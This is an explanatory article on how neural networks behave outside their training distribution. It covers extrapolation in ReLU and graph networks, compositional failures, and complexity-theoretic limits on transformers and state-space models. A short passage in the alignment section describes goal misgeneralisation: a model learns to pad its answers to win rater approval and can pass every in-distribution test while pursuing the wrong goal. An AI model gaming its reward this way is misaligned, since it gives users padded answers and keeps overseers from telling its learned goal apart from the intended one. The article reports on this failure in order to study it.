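# The limits of neural networks beyond their training distribution, and what they mean for AI alignment

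## What it means to generalise beyond the training distribution

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's success on examples it was not trained on. The models discussed here are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, developers give it examples, compute a score of its errors (the loss), and run an optimisation procedure, usually a form of gradient descent, that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss.

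The training distribution is the range of cases that a network's training examples come from, together with how often each case occurs. A new case from the same distribution is in distribution (ID). A case that the distribution never or almost never produces is out of distribution (OOD). For a network trained on chest scans from one hospital, next month's scans from the same machines are ID, but scans from another hospital with a different scanner may well be OOD.

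Developers usually check a network by setting some examples aside at random and measuring its accuracy on them after training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover other data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) writes the error in deployment as the error on the training distribution plus a term for the change in distribution. Statistical theory has good tools for bounding the first term, but the second has no useful bound without some assumption about how the training and deployment distributions relate.

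### Kinds and degrees of shift

Inputs can differ from the training distribution in many ways, and a network may handle one difference but fail on another. The simplest case is a new input value, such as a temperature of 45 degrees for a network trained only on 0 to 30. Length generalisation means staying correct on inputs longer than any in training. Compositional generalisation means staying correct on new combinations of familiar parts, such as a blue square for a network trained on red squares and blue hearts.

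Correlations in the training data can also fail to hold in new data. In an example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), every square in the training data is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue. A network can then identify the shapes perfectly from colour alone, but it will fail once colours vary. A blue square both breaks the correlation and is a new combination of shape and colour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous.

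In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) treat difficulty as separate from length. They measure it by the complexity of the simplest solution, for instance the number of steps it needs. A network that has learned to read the Roman numerals II, IV and XX has to combine more operations to read LXXXIX. Longer inputs are often more difficult, but a long string of the letter "a" is trivial to process, and a short logic puzzle can take many steps.

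Test data can differ from the training distribution to varying degrees. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained a network on addition with inputs of up to length 16, alongside related and simpler tasks with inputs of up to length 32. Lengths 17 to 32 were therefore new for addition but familiar from the other tasks, and accuracy on them fluctuated widely during training. Above length 32, which was new for every task, accuracy stayed low. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measures the distance from the training data for tasks that chain several operations together. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how often each operation occurs in each position, and how often each pair of operations occurs side by side, in the test and training data. The divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and infinite when the test data contains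 a position or pairing of operations that never occurs in the training data.

### The main architectures

A network's behaviour on inputs outside its training distribution depends partly on its architecture, the layers, connections and operations that stay fixed while training adjusts the weights.

A feedforward network passes a fixed-length list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Every input position has its own weights, so a pattern learned at one position does not automatically carry over to another.

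A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every location, so when it learns a pattern in one corner of the picture, it also detects that pattern in the others. A graph network takes objects and the links between them as input. For each object, it repeatedly combines information from the object's neighbours using one shared rule, so the same network can run on graphs of any size.

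Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time, using the same rule at each step to update a state, which is a list of numbers of fixed size. A longer input therefore gets more successive steps but no more memory. State-space models also carry a fixed-size state, but they restrict the update, usually to one that is linear in the state, so that computers can process a long sequence largely in parallel.

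Essentially all large language models use the transformer architecture (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and usually adds a positional encoding, which marks the token's place. Each layer then applies attention, followed by a small feedforward network at each position. Attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the contents. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer input adds parallel work but no successive steps, unless the model writes out intermediate text (a chain of thought) and reads it back.

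### Why training data leave behaviour elsewhere open

Zhao proves that training data alone cannot guarantee success on cases they don't cover. The proof uses a region of inputs that has zero probability in training and positive probability in deployment, and two rules that give opposite answers inside that region and the same answers everywhere else. Both rules produce identical training data, so a procedure that learns only from those data cannot distinguish between them. Any answer it gives inside the region is wrong under one of the two rules.

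The proof allows the answers in the unseen region to be anything at all, but real answers are rarely that arbitrary. Networks can therefore succeed outside their training distribution, though the proof implies that when they do, something besides the data is responsible. This is inductive bias, which is whatever makes training prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. The architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights all contribute to it.

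Real networks show the same freedom. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stress that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in fundamentally different ways, and so generalise differently. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and found it in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In an early demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on one dataset to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor").

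A common view is that training favours simpler solutions. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on, makes this precise. It gives each candidate solution a score of roughly *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss and *λ* is a measure of its complexity. A lower score means a more probable solution, so if two solutions fit equally well, the simpler one is more probable. When data are scarce, a simpler solution can be more probable even if it fits worse. For example, if its average loss is 0.01 higher and its complexity 10 lower, it remains more probable until about 9,100 examples. This result concerns Bayesian inference, though, and the evidence that gradient descent behaves similarly comes mostly from small models.

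Even a preference for simplicity would not determine how a network behaves out of distribution. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct whole numbers, and every network they analysed sorted lists of that length perfectly. When they disabled attention in the second layer, some networks sorted as well as before and others failed, which showed that the networks had learned two different algorithms. Only the networks that used attention in both layers could also sort longer lists.

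The cause was that one-layer solutions could not sort runs of consecutive numbers such as 41, 42, 43. Such runs are unusual in a random list of 16, so the weakness hardly affected the loss. In longer lists the numbers are closer together, and these runs become normal. On a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, the simpler solution instead generalised better.

### Three limits, and the evidence for each

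A network may fail on new cases because no setting of its weights computes the right answers. This is a limit of the architecture's expressivity, the range of functions it can compute. If a suitable setting exists but training does not find it, the problem is one of learnability. Training may also find the solution on only some runs. In the sorting experiment, with a vocabulary of 128 numbers, 26 of 100 random starting points led to the algorithm that works on longer lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues raised the scale of the second layer's starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013, all of them did. When they instead raised the first layer's scale to 0.012, none did.

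Addition shows a similar split. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of random starting points on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. One-layer networks had perfect in-distribution accuracy but never generalised to the longer sums at any width tested. At larger sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one successful and one not, so an average over runs would describe neither. Increasing the size further moved more runs into the successful cluster.

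Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that transformers could not fit even their training data on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They interpret this as a failure of optimisation, not a limit on what transformers can express. One explanation, from earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, is that changing any single digit changes the answer. Weights that compute such a sensitive function lie in a narrow, isolated minimum of the loss. Gradient descent has trouble reaching this minimum, and small changes to the weights ruin the solution.

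Researchers have several ways to tell these limits apart, but none is sufficient alone. An impossibility proof covers every setting of the weights, which no experiment can do, but it applies to an idealised network. For example, if each attention unit could draw on exactly one position, no transformer could decide for strings of every length whether most symbols are 1s. Real transformers average over many positions, and in experiments by Altabaa and colleagues they learned this majority task and stayed correct on longer strings.

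Proofs that a solution exists are weaker guides to practice than proofs that none does. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) proves that certain weights exist but, as its limitations section states, makes no claim about whether gradient-based training could find them. The absence of an impossibility proof is a weaker guide still. One theory that Altabaa and colleagues tested, which compares transformers to circuits of fixed depth, rules out only two of their nineteen tasks. Small transformers failed on eleven, even at the input sizes on which they had trained. Across the seven theories compared, predictions of failure were much more accurate than predictions of success.

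A learnability proof accounts for training, usually in idealised form. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for a certain class of tasks, a procedure that always selects the least complex transformer that fits all inputs up to some length will stay correct on longer inputs. The proof holds for that procedure but not necessarily for gradient descent, and the sorting result shows how much the outcome of gradient descent can depend on the starting weights.

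Held-out tests measure actual trained networks, but their design limits what the results can show. Altabaa and colleagues trained on inputs of 8 to 32 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 256. For each task they trained 135 networks, covering three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five random starts, and they counted an input length as solved if any single network passed at every length up to it. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the typical run, and it doesn't establish that any of the networks would succeed at length 10,000.

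Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. In some cases, no amount of data or training time produced any real generalisation, even though the models could fit the training data perfectly. This is strong evidence of a practical limit, but on its own it does not show whether the architecture cannot represent the solution or training fails to find it.

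### Language models and alignment

The training distribution can be stated exactly for a sorting task, but not for a language model trained on much of the internet. Zhao describes such a model's training data as a mixture of many sources, usually undisclosed, so the model may look robust on a test only because the test resembles something in the mixture. There is also no agreed measure of distance between texts. Almost any long prompt is new as an exact string, but almost any prompt resembles something in the training data.

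Researchers have tried different ways to establish that test cases are out of distribution (OOD). *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on synthetic children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then introduced typos, which could safely be treated as OOD. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, statistically estimated how far its unusual images overlapped with the training data of open models, and used that estimate as a premise when testing closed ones. A claim about a large language model's OOD behaviour is therefore most informative when it specifies how the cases are new, such as in their length, the combination of skills they require or the kind of decision they involve. It should also specify the stage of training, because a situation that is common in internet text may be entirely absent from the much smaller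 set of examples that developers later use to shape the model's conduct.

Results from small networks do not necessarily carry over to pretrained language models. Small transformers learned the majority task, but none of the five pretrained models that Altabaa and colleagues tested succeeded at 128 symbols with written reasoning switched off.

Alignment, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the term, is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what a human wants. Developers pursue it mainly through training data, such as examples of good answers and human judgements about which of two answers is better. This data covers only the situations somebody thought to include, so developers rely on good behaviour carrying over to the rest. It may not carry over. In a small example from Zhao, raters often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, and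 a model trained on their preferences can end up padding its answers. The ratings fit "be informative" and "be long" about equally well, and the difference appears only in answers that nobody rated. The same ambiguity can lead a system to learn the wrong goal in more consequential cases, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation, and such a system could pass every test drawn from the situations it trained on.

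## How feedforward, convolutional and graph networks extrapolate

A network extrapolates when it makes predictions for inputs outside the region its training distribution covers. Feedforward networks are the simplest case, and researchers have proved more about them than about other designs. They are also components of graph networks and transformers, so their limits carry over to these larger systems.

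### Straight lines beyond the data

Many feedforward networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that outside the training range, such a network quickly approaches a linear function along each direction from the origin.

The reason is easiest to see in a network with a single layer of units. If the network's input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction at a constant rate, the number entering each unit also changes at a constant rate, so it can cross zero at most once. After the last crossing, each unit's output either stays at zero or changes at a constant rate. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so it then follows a straight line. The same reasoning applies layer by layer to deeper networks.

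This argument holds for any weights, but it doesn't establish how far out the last crossing lies, so a network might follow a curve well beyond its training data before straightening. Xu and colleagues therefore analysed training too. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network that minimises squared error in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation with an infinitely wide network, suitably scaled random starting weights and infinitely small training steps. In this regime, a trained network's prediction is a combination of the training answers, weighted using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs called the kernel. Xu and colleagues proved that the slope along *v* converges to a constant at rate O(1/*t*), so moving ten times farther out makes the bound on the remaining difference ten times smaller.

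Real networks have finite width and are trained in finite steps, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The pattern still appeared in experiments with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, R² was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Suppose a network has learned *y* = *x*² perfectly for inputs between −1 and 1. The curve's slope at *x* = 1 is 2. If the network continues at that slope, it predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at *x* = 3, where the correct answer is 9. At *x* = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. A real network only approximates the curve, so its slope at *x* = 1 may not be exactly 2. But Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained small ReLU networks on a quadratic, a line and a sine wave, and found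 that they typically continued the local trend at the edge of the data.

### Periodic functions

Networks built from ReLU or tanh units can fit a sine wave closely on any bounded interval, but they cannot continue it indefinitely. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that a ReLU network of any fixed size becomes linear far from the origin, and that a tanh network, whose units level off at −1 and 1, becomes constant. These theorems hold for every setting of the weights, so the obstacle is what the networks can represent.

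Ziyin and colleagues proposed a different unit, called Snake, which computes *x* + sin²(*x*), a rising line with a ripple. They proved that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function along the whole number line. In their experiment, a Snake network continued a sine wave beyond its training data with the right frequency but a slightly wrong height.

*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) used the same set-up and got less encouraging results. In Snake networks, training often pushed the frequency as high as possible instead of finding the right one. When the frequency inside the units was trainable, the networks failed to learn even the Snake function. The new unit had removed the limit on what the networks could express, but gradient descent still often missed the solution.

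Xu and colleagues had similar results with other units. Networks extrapolated well when their units resembled the target function, so choosing the units amounts to guessing that function's form in advance. Tanh units could extrapolate a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough. Squaring units could extrapolate a quadratic in a two-layer network, but not in a four-layer one, because stacked squares produce higher powers.

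### What a ReLU network can extrapolate

Linear extrapolation can be accurate when the target function is also linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime, given enough data, converges to the correct linear function everywhere. The training distribution must cover every direction from the origin, and a cube of inputs of any size centred on the origin meets this condition.

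The requirement is stricter than for ordinary linear regression, where *d* independent examples determine a linear function of *d* variables. A ReLU network can represent functions that bend, so data on one side of the origin do not determine its slope on the other. For instance, *y* = *x* and *y* = |*x*| agree on all positive inputs. The smallest sufficient training set that Xu and colleagues analysed has 2*d* examples, one on each side of the origin along each of *d* perpendicular directions. In experiments, errors outside the training range were small when the training data covered all directions, and much larger when one variable was held constant or some variables were restricted to one sign.

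Xu and colleagues point out that misleading correlations can break this condition. If a collection of images shows camels only in deserts, the data lack some combinations of features.

### Building the nonlinear part into a graph network

Most useful tasks are nonlinear, but graph networks had already succeeded on some of them, including finding shortest paths in graphs larger than those in training. Xu and colleagues explain this success by examining which part of the task the network has to learn.

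The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node of a graph. It begins with distance 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else, then repeatedly updates each node *u* from its neighbours *v*:

*d*ₖ(*u*) = min over *v* of [*d*ₖ₋₁(*v*) + *w*(*v*, *u*)]

Here *w*(*v*, *u*) is the length of the link between *v* and *u*, and *d*ₖ is the shortest distance using at most *k* links. If one neighbour has distance 3 and a link of length 4, and another has distance 5 and a link of length 1, the update gives min(3 + 4, 5 + 1) = 6.

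Like Bellman–Ford, a graph network repeatedly updates each node from its neighbours. In the usual design, a small feedforward module processes the information from each neighbour, and the network adds up the results. To reproduce Bellman–Ford with a sum, the module has to learn a nonlinear function. It can approximate that function over the distances that occur in training, but at larger distances its output becomes linear and is therefore wrong. If the network takes the minimum instead of the sum, the module only has to add *d* and *w*, which is a linear function it can extrapolate.

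Xu and colleagues call this match linear algorithmic alignment, and propose that a network extrapolates well when its design or its inputs supply the nonlinear steps. They proved this only for a simpler task, finding the largest number of links at any node, on graphs whose nodes all have identical features. Their experiments also covered shortest paths and used test graphs with new sizes, structures, link lengths and node features. Building in the right operation greatly reduced the error on these new graphs, and made less difference on graphs from the training distribution.

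The nonlinear part can also go into the input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues calculated a term for the pull between each pair of bodies and gave it to the network. The network then predicted better for unfamiliar masses and distances, even though the term added no information beyond the masses and positions already in the input. In both cases, a person had to know a good deal about the solution beforehand to supply the step that the network could not have learned in a form that extrapolates.

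The training graphs still have to be varied enough. When the task is to find the largest number of links that any node has, the theorem's condition fails if, for example, every training graph is a ring, where each node has exactly two links. In the experiments, errors were higher after training on rings. For shortest paths, errors were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense.

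Much less is certain without such restrictions on the network. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) reviews a theorem by Yehudai and colleagues about test graphs that each contain at least one node with surroundings unlike any in training. For any numerical prediction task that a graph network can solve, there is a slightly deeper network that is perfect on the training distribution but wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on every such test graph. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this network, but the training data cannot rule it out.

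*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea of alignment into a guarantee for networks with a built-in minimum operation, trained with a loss that also penalises the number of nonzero weights. The paper constructs a small set of training graphs and proves that any network whose loss on this set is close enough to the lowest possible carries out a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps on graphs of any size. The relative error is proportional to the gap between the network's loss and the lowest possible loss. The proof first finds the fewest nonzero weights that can fit the training graphs, then shows that networks this sparse cannot fit them with a different rule.

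The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach such a low loss, but developers can check the loss after training. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues used a related penalty that suits gradient descent, and the trained network met the theorem's conditions. Its error on 200 test graphs with new sizes and shapes was 0.006. The same architecture trained without the penalty had an error of 0.288, so the built-in minimum was not enough by itself.

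Researchers have since extended such guarantees beyond shortest paths. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives general conditions under which a graph network can learn an algorithm from small examples and approximate it on inputs of any size. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) instead trains the network's modules on an algorithm's individual instructions, and proves that, in the NTK regime, they can learn to execute the whole algorithm exactly. How much information each node can store still limits how large a graph the network can process correctly.

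### Reverting to a constant

Image classifiers seem at first to behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that their predictions often moved towards one constant answer as inputs became less like the training data. This answer was close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best single prediction one can make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that solution assigns each category a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

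Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks on images and a transformer on text, across eight datasets. They measured how unusual the test data were by training a simple model to distinguish them from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the constant. The evidence for text is thin. It comes from a single dataset of Amazon reviews, and they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified.

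Their explanation is that the layers of a trained network respond strongly to a limited set of patterns common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants each layer adds. In the networks they examined, these constants alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

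This is compatible with linear extrapolation, because the two results concern different kinds of distance from the data. Xu and colleagues consider inputs that grow without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images, for example by rotating them or adding noise, and their theory assumes inputs of bounded size. Ziomek and colleagues add that for inputs with very many dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is roughly constant until the inputs become fairly large. The same network could therefore give a near-average output for a strange image and a huge output for an image whose pixel values were all multiplied by a million.

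Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread. Ziomek and colleagues proved that, in the idealised case of infinite width, a feedforward network with at least one layer normalisation step has a finite bound on its predictions across all inputs, when those predictions are averaged over random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on training, since some weights fit the data perfectly but give arbitrarily large outputs even with normalisation.

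When tested on proteins larger than any in training, networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for a network without it. In distribution, their scores were nearly equal. Ziomek and colleagues stress that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. In the *y* = *x*² example, the true value at *x* = 3 is 9, so a network that levelled off near 1 would be further from the truth than one that continued to 5.

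Reversion to a constant also has exceptions. Images altered to fool a classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. One kind of speckled noise in photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age. Its estimates rose as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

When a network does revert, developers can choose what it reverts to. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten image categories, a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They trained one network to predict the reward of each option. Guessing a label without seeing the image earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so declining is better. As the images became noisier, the network declined more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. Across four image datasets, the two approaches earned similar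 rewards in distribution, but the reward predictor increasingly outperformed the classifier as the shift grew.

### Passing a test without learning the expected rule

Another kind of shift combines familiar parts in new ways, and standard architectures can fail completely on it. *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) introduces two tasks in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids. The network receives an instruction and an image of one object on a 32 × 32 grid. It must redraw the image with the object shifted by five pixels in one of two directions in the first task, and rotated by 90 or 180 degrees in the second.

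Dimitriadis and Samothrakis trained a feedforward network, a convolutional network and a transformer on four of the eight possible combinations of two shapes, two colours and two instructions. Of the remaining four, three differed from some training combination in one respect, and the last differed from every training combination in at least two. They counted an answer as correct only if every pixel was right.

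All three did well on new images of the trained combinations. On the shifting task, the transformer solved about 40% of the images that were one step away, and the other two solved at most 10%. None of them solved any images at two steps. The convolutional network's ability to recognise a shape in any position did not help it recombine shapes with instructions. In almost all its errors at one step, it moved the correct object in the wrong direction, apparently because it had tied each kind of object to the movement that accompanied it in training.

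Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also designed a network that builds its output by copying pixels from the input. For each pixel, it selects a column and then a row, which favours moving whole rows and columns together. This network solved every image in the shifting task, even at two steps, but it failed the rotation task at two steps, as did every other network.

The copying step records where each pixel came from, which makes it possible to inspect how the successful network worked. It moved rows and columns as blocks and did not treat the object as a unit. The study concludes that the network had not learned compositional features, meaning separate representations of objects and actions that it could recombine. The rotation result is less direct evidence for this because it comes from networks trained separately on rotation. It mainly shows that the built-in preference suits one task and not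 the other. The study used small networks trained from scratch with little tuning, so it does not show how large pretrained models would perform.

On the shifting task, moving blocks of pixels and moving an object produce the same pictures, so the network's score cannot show which of the two it was doing. More generally, an OOD test can rule out a rule only if that rule would fail the test.

The shortest-path networks are another example. On random graphs with 1,000 nodes, the network that Nerem and colleagues trained without the sparsity penalty had an average relative error of 0.018, about the same as on graphs with 100 nodes. Its error rose to 0.095 when they ran it three times in succession to find longer paths, so its low error on larger graphs did not mean it had learned a rule that works at any size. The error of the network trained with the penalty stayed at 0.004.

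## What recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models can compute on longer inputs

Many tasks on sequences need more successive steps as the input gets longer, just as a graph network needs more rounds to find longer paths. A recurrent network takes more steps on longer inputs, but a transformer takes a fixed number, which limits what it can compute, whatever its weights.

### Tracking a changing state

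State tracking means keeping an accurate record of a situation through a sequence of updates. A simple example is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare it to following a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone. A harder example is working out where each of five balls in a row ends up after a list of instructions such as "swap the balls in positions 1 and 3". The balls can be in any of 120 orders.

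A recurrent network can do both tasks by updating a state after each input. For parity, the state records whether the switch is off (0) or on (1). If the switch starts at 0 and the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes 1, 1, 0 and finally 1, so the number of 1s is odd. For the balls, the state records which of the 120 orders is current, and each instruction determines the next order. Standard constructions can build any finite table of such updates into the weights of a one-layer recurrent network. A longer input requires more updates, but the same weights still work.

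A transformer must process all the symbols in a fixed number of successive steps. It can do this for parity because the order of the symbols doesn't matter. A string of four symbols has an odd number of 1s if it has at least one but not at least two, or at least three but not at least four. These comparisons can all run at once, so a longer string needs more comparisons but no more successive steps.

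The order of swaps does matter. Suppose balls A, B and C are in positions 1, 2 and 3. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives B, C, A, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B, so counting the swaps is not enough to find the final arrangement. One parallel method is to combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so a network of fixed depth using this method has too few layers for long enough inputs.

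### The TC⁰ limit on transformers

Complexity theory studies whether a cleverer method could finish in a fixed number of rounds. It models parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The method for parity above is such a circuit.

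Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes log precision, meaning the number of bits in each internal value grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. This is enough for a value to point to any position in the input, but not enough for one vector to store the whole input. Real transformers use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is more restrictive. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program assumed infinite precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than is practical, so the exact number of bits does not seem to be what limits transformers.

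The pairwise method for the balls belongs to a class called NC¹, in which depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. In 1989 David Barrington proved that the five-object task is NC¹-complete, meaning that no task in the class is harder. If TC⁰ contained this task, it would therefore contain all of NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no log-precision transformer can solve the task at every length. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that even the new proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

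Five is the smallest number of objects for which this happens. With four or fewer, the rearrangements form a solvable group, which breaks down into layers within which order doesn't matter, and circuits of fixed depth can exploit this. The input format also matters. Merrill and colleagues proved that following a chess game is NC¹-complete when the record gives only the starting and target square of each move. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

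The TC⁰ result covers only exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so it doesn't rule out a transformer that tracks fifty swaps perfectly. It also doesn't apply to models that read back their own output, as in a chain of thought. TC⁰ is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute. It contains parity, so the theorem can't explain why transformers do so badly on that task, which Hahn and Rofin attribute to training. C-RASP, a formal language built on counting symbols, more closely describes what transformers can do.

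Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's parallel design, which also makes it practical to train at massive scale. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### Why state-space models share the limit

State-space models looked like a possible exception, since they update a state as recurrent networks do. Merrill and colleagues showed that the common versions are not one. In these models the state *h* changes with each input *x* according to

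*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *A*ₜ, the transition matrix, determines how the old state carries over, and *B*ₜ determines how the new input enters. If the state starts at zero, three updates give

*h*₃ = *A*₃*A*₂*B*₁*x*₁ + *A*₃*B*₂*x*₂ + *B*₃*x*₃

A computer can calculate the three terms separately and add them, without computing *h*₁ or *h*₂. The only part that might need many successive steps is the product of the transition matrices. In S4, an early state-space model, the matrix is the same at every step, so the product is a power of that matrix. In Mamba, a widely used successor, the matrix depends on the input but is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and the product only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do both calculations, so S4 and Mamba are in TC⁰, like the transformer. Recurrent networks don't have this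 limit because they apply a nonlinear function at every update, so the chain of updates doesn't unroll into a sum. Mamba also has nonlinear functions, but it applies them outside the state update, so its updates still unroll into a sum.

An earlier paper showed that linear state-space models can simulate recurrent networks. Its proof allowed an unlimited number of layers, so the results do not conflict.

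Merrill and colleagues then trained networks on three tasks, each with 60 possible states. The first, also NC¹-complete, used the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can reach. The second was addition on a 60-minute clock, where the order of the inputs makes no difference. Order mattered in the third, but its group was solvable, so TC⁰ circuits can compute it. For each input length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. A one-layer recurrent network was enough at every length. On both tasks where order mattered, the transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

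These networks were trained and tested at the same length, so their failures are not failures to extrapolate. Networks too shallow for a given length could not learn the task even from examples of that length. The result for the solvable group is harder to interpret, because a solution exists in TC⁰, but these architectures may be unable to express it or training may not find it. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed fewer, which suggests that they are better at approximate tracking.

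### Repairing the transition

Merrill and colleagues proved that either of two changes lets a single layer solve the five-ball task. The first adds a nonlinear function to each update, which turns the model into a recurrent network and makes training hard to parallelise. The second lets each input select a full transition matrix, not just a diagonal one. Each swap can then have a matrix that exchanges the corresponding entries of the state, and multiplying the matrices carries out the swaps in order. A computer can still do much of this work in parallel using the pairwise method. In their experiments, a one-layer model of the second kind matched the recurrent network. They left open whether it would be practical for large language models, and noted that long products of matrices can make gradients vanish or explode.

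Smaller changes are enough for simpler tasks. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (Li and Lu, 2026) reviews results showing that the original Mamba cannot solve parity at finite precision because its multipliers are never negative. For example, if a model halves its state and adds 1 whenever it reads a 1, a string of 1s produces the states 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. The values for odd and even counts get closer until rounding makes them identical. With a multiplier of −1 for each 1 and +1 for each 0, a state that starts at 1 flips between −1 and 1, and its sign gives the parity. The title of *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) refers to this change, since the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are the multipliers.

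Counting the 1s in an input modulo 3 needs a cycle of three states, which a single real multiplier cannot provide. Multiplying by a complex number of magnitude 1 rotates the state, so if each 1 turns it by 120 degrees, three of them return it to its starting point. The magnitude has to be exactly 1. At 0.99, about 53% of the original signal remains after 64 steps, and less than 0.01% after 1,000.

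These repairs don't let a model track the five balls if its transitions remain diagonal. Merrill and colleagues' theorem covers negative multipliers as well as positive ones, so such a model is still in TC⁰. Swaps require matrices that mix the entries of the state. These matrices also need negative eigenvalues, because swapping two stored numbers changes the sign of their difference.

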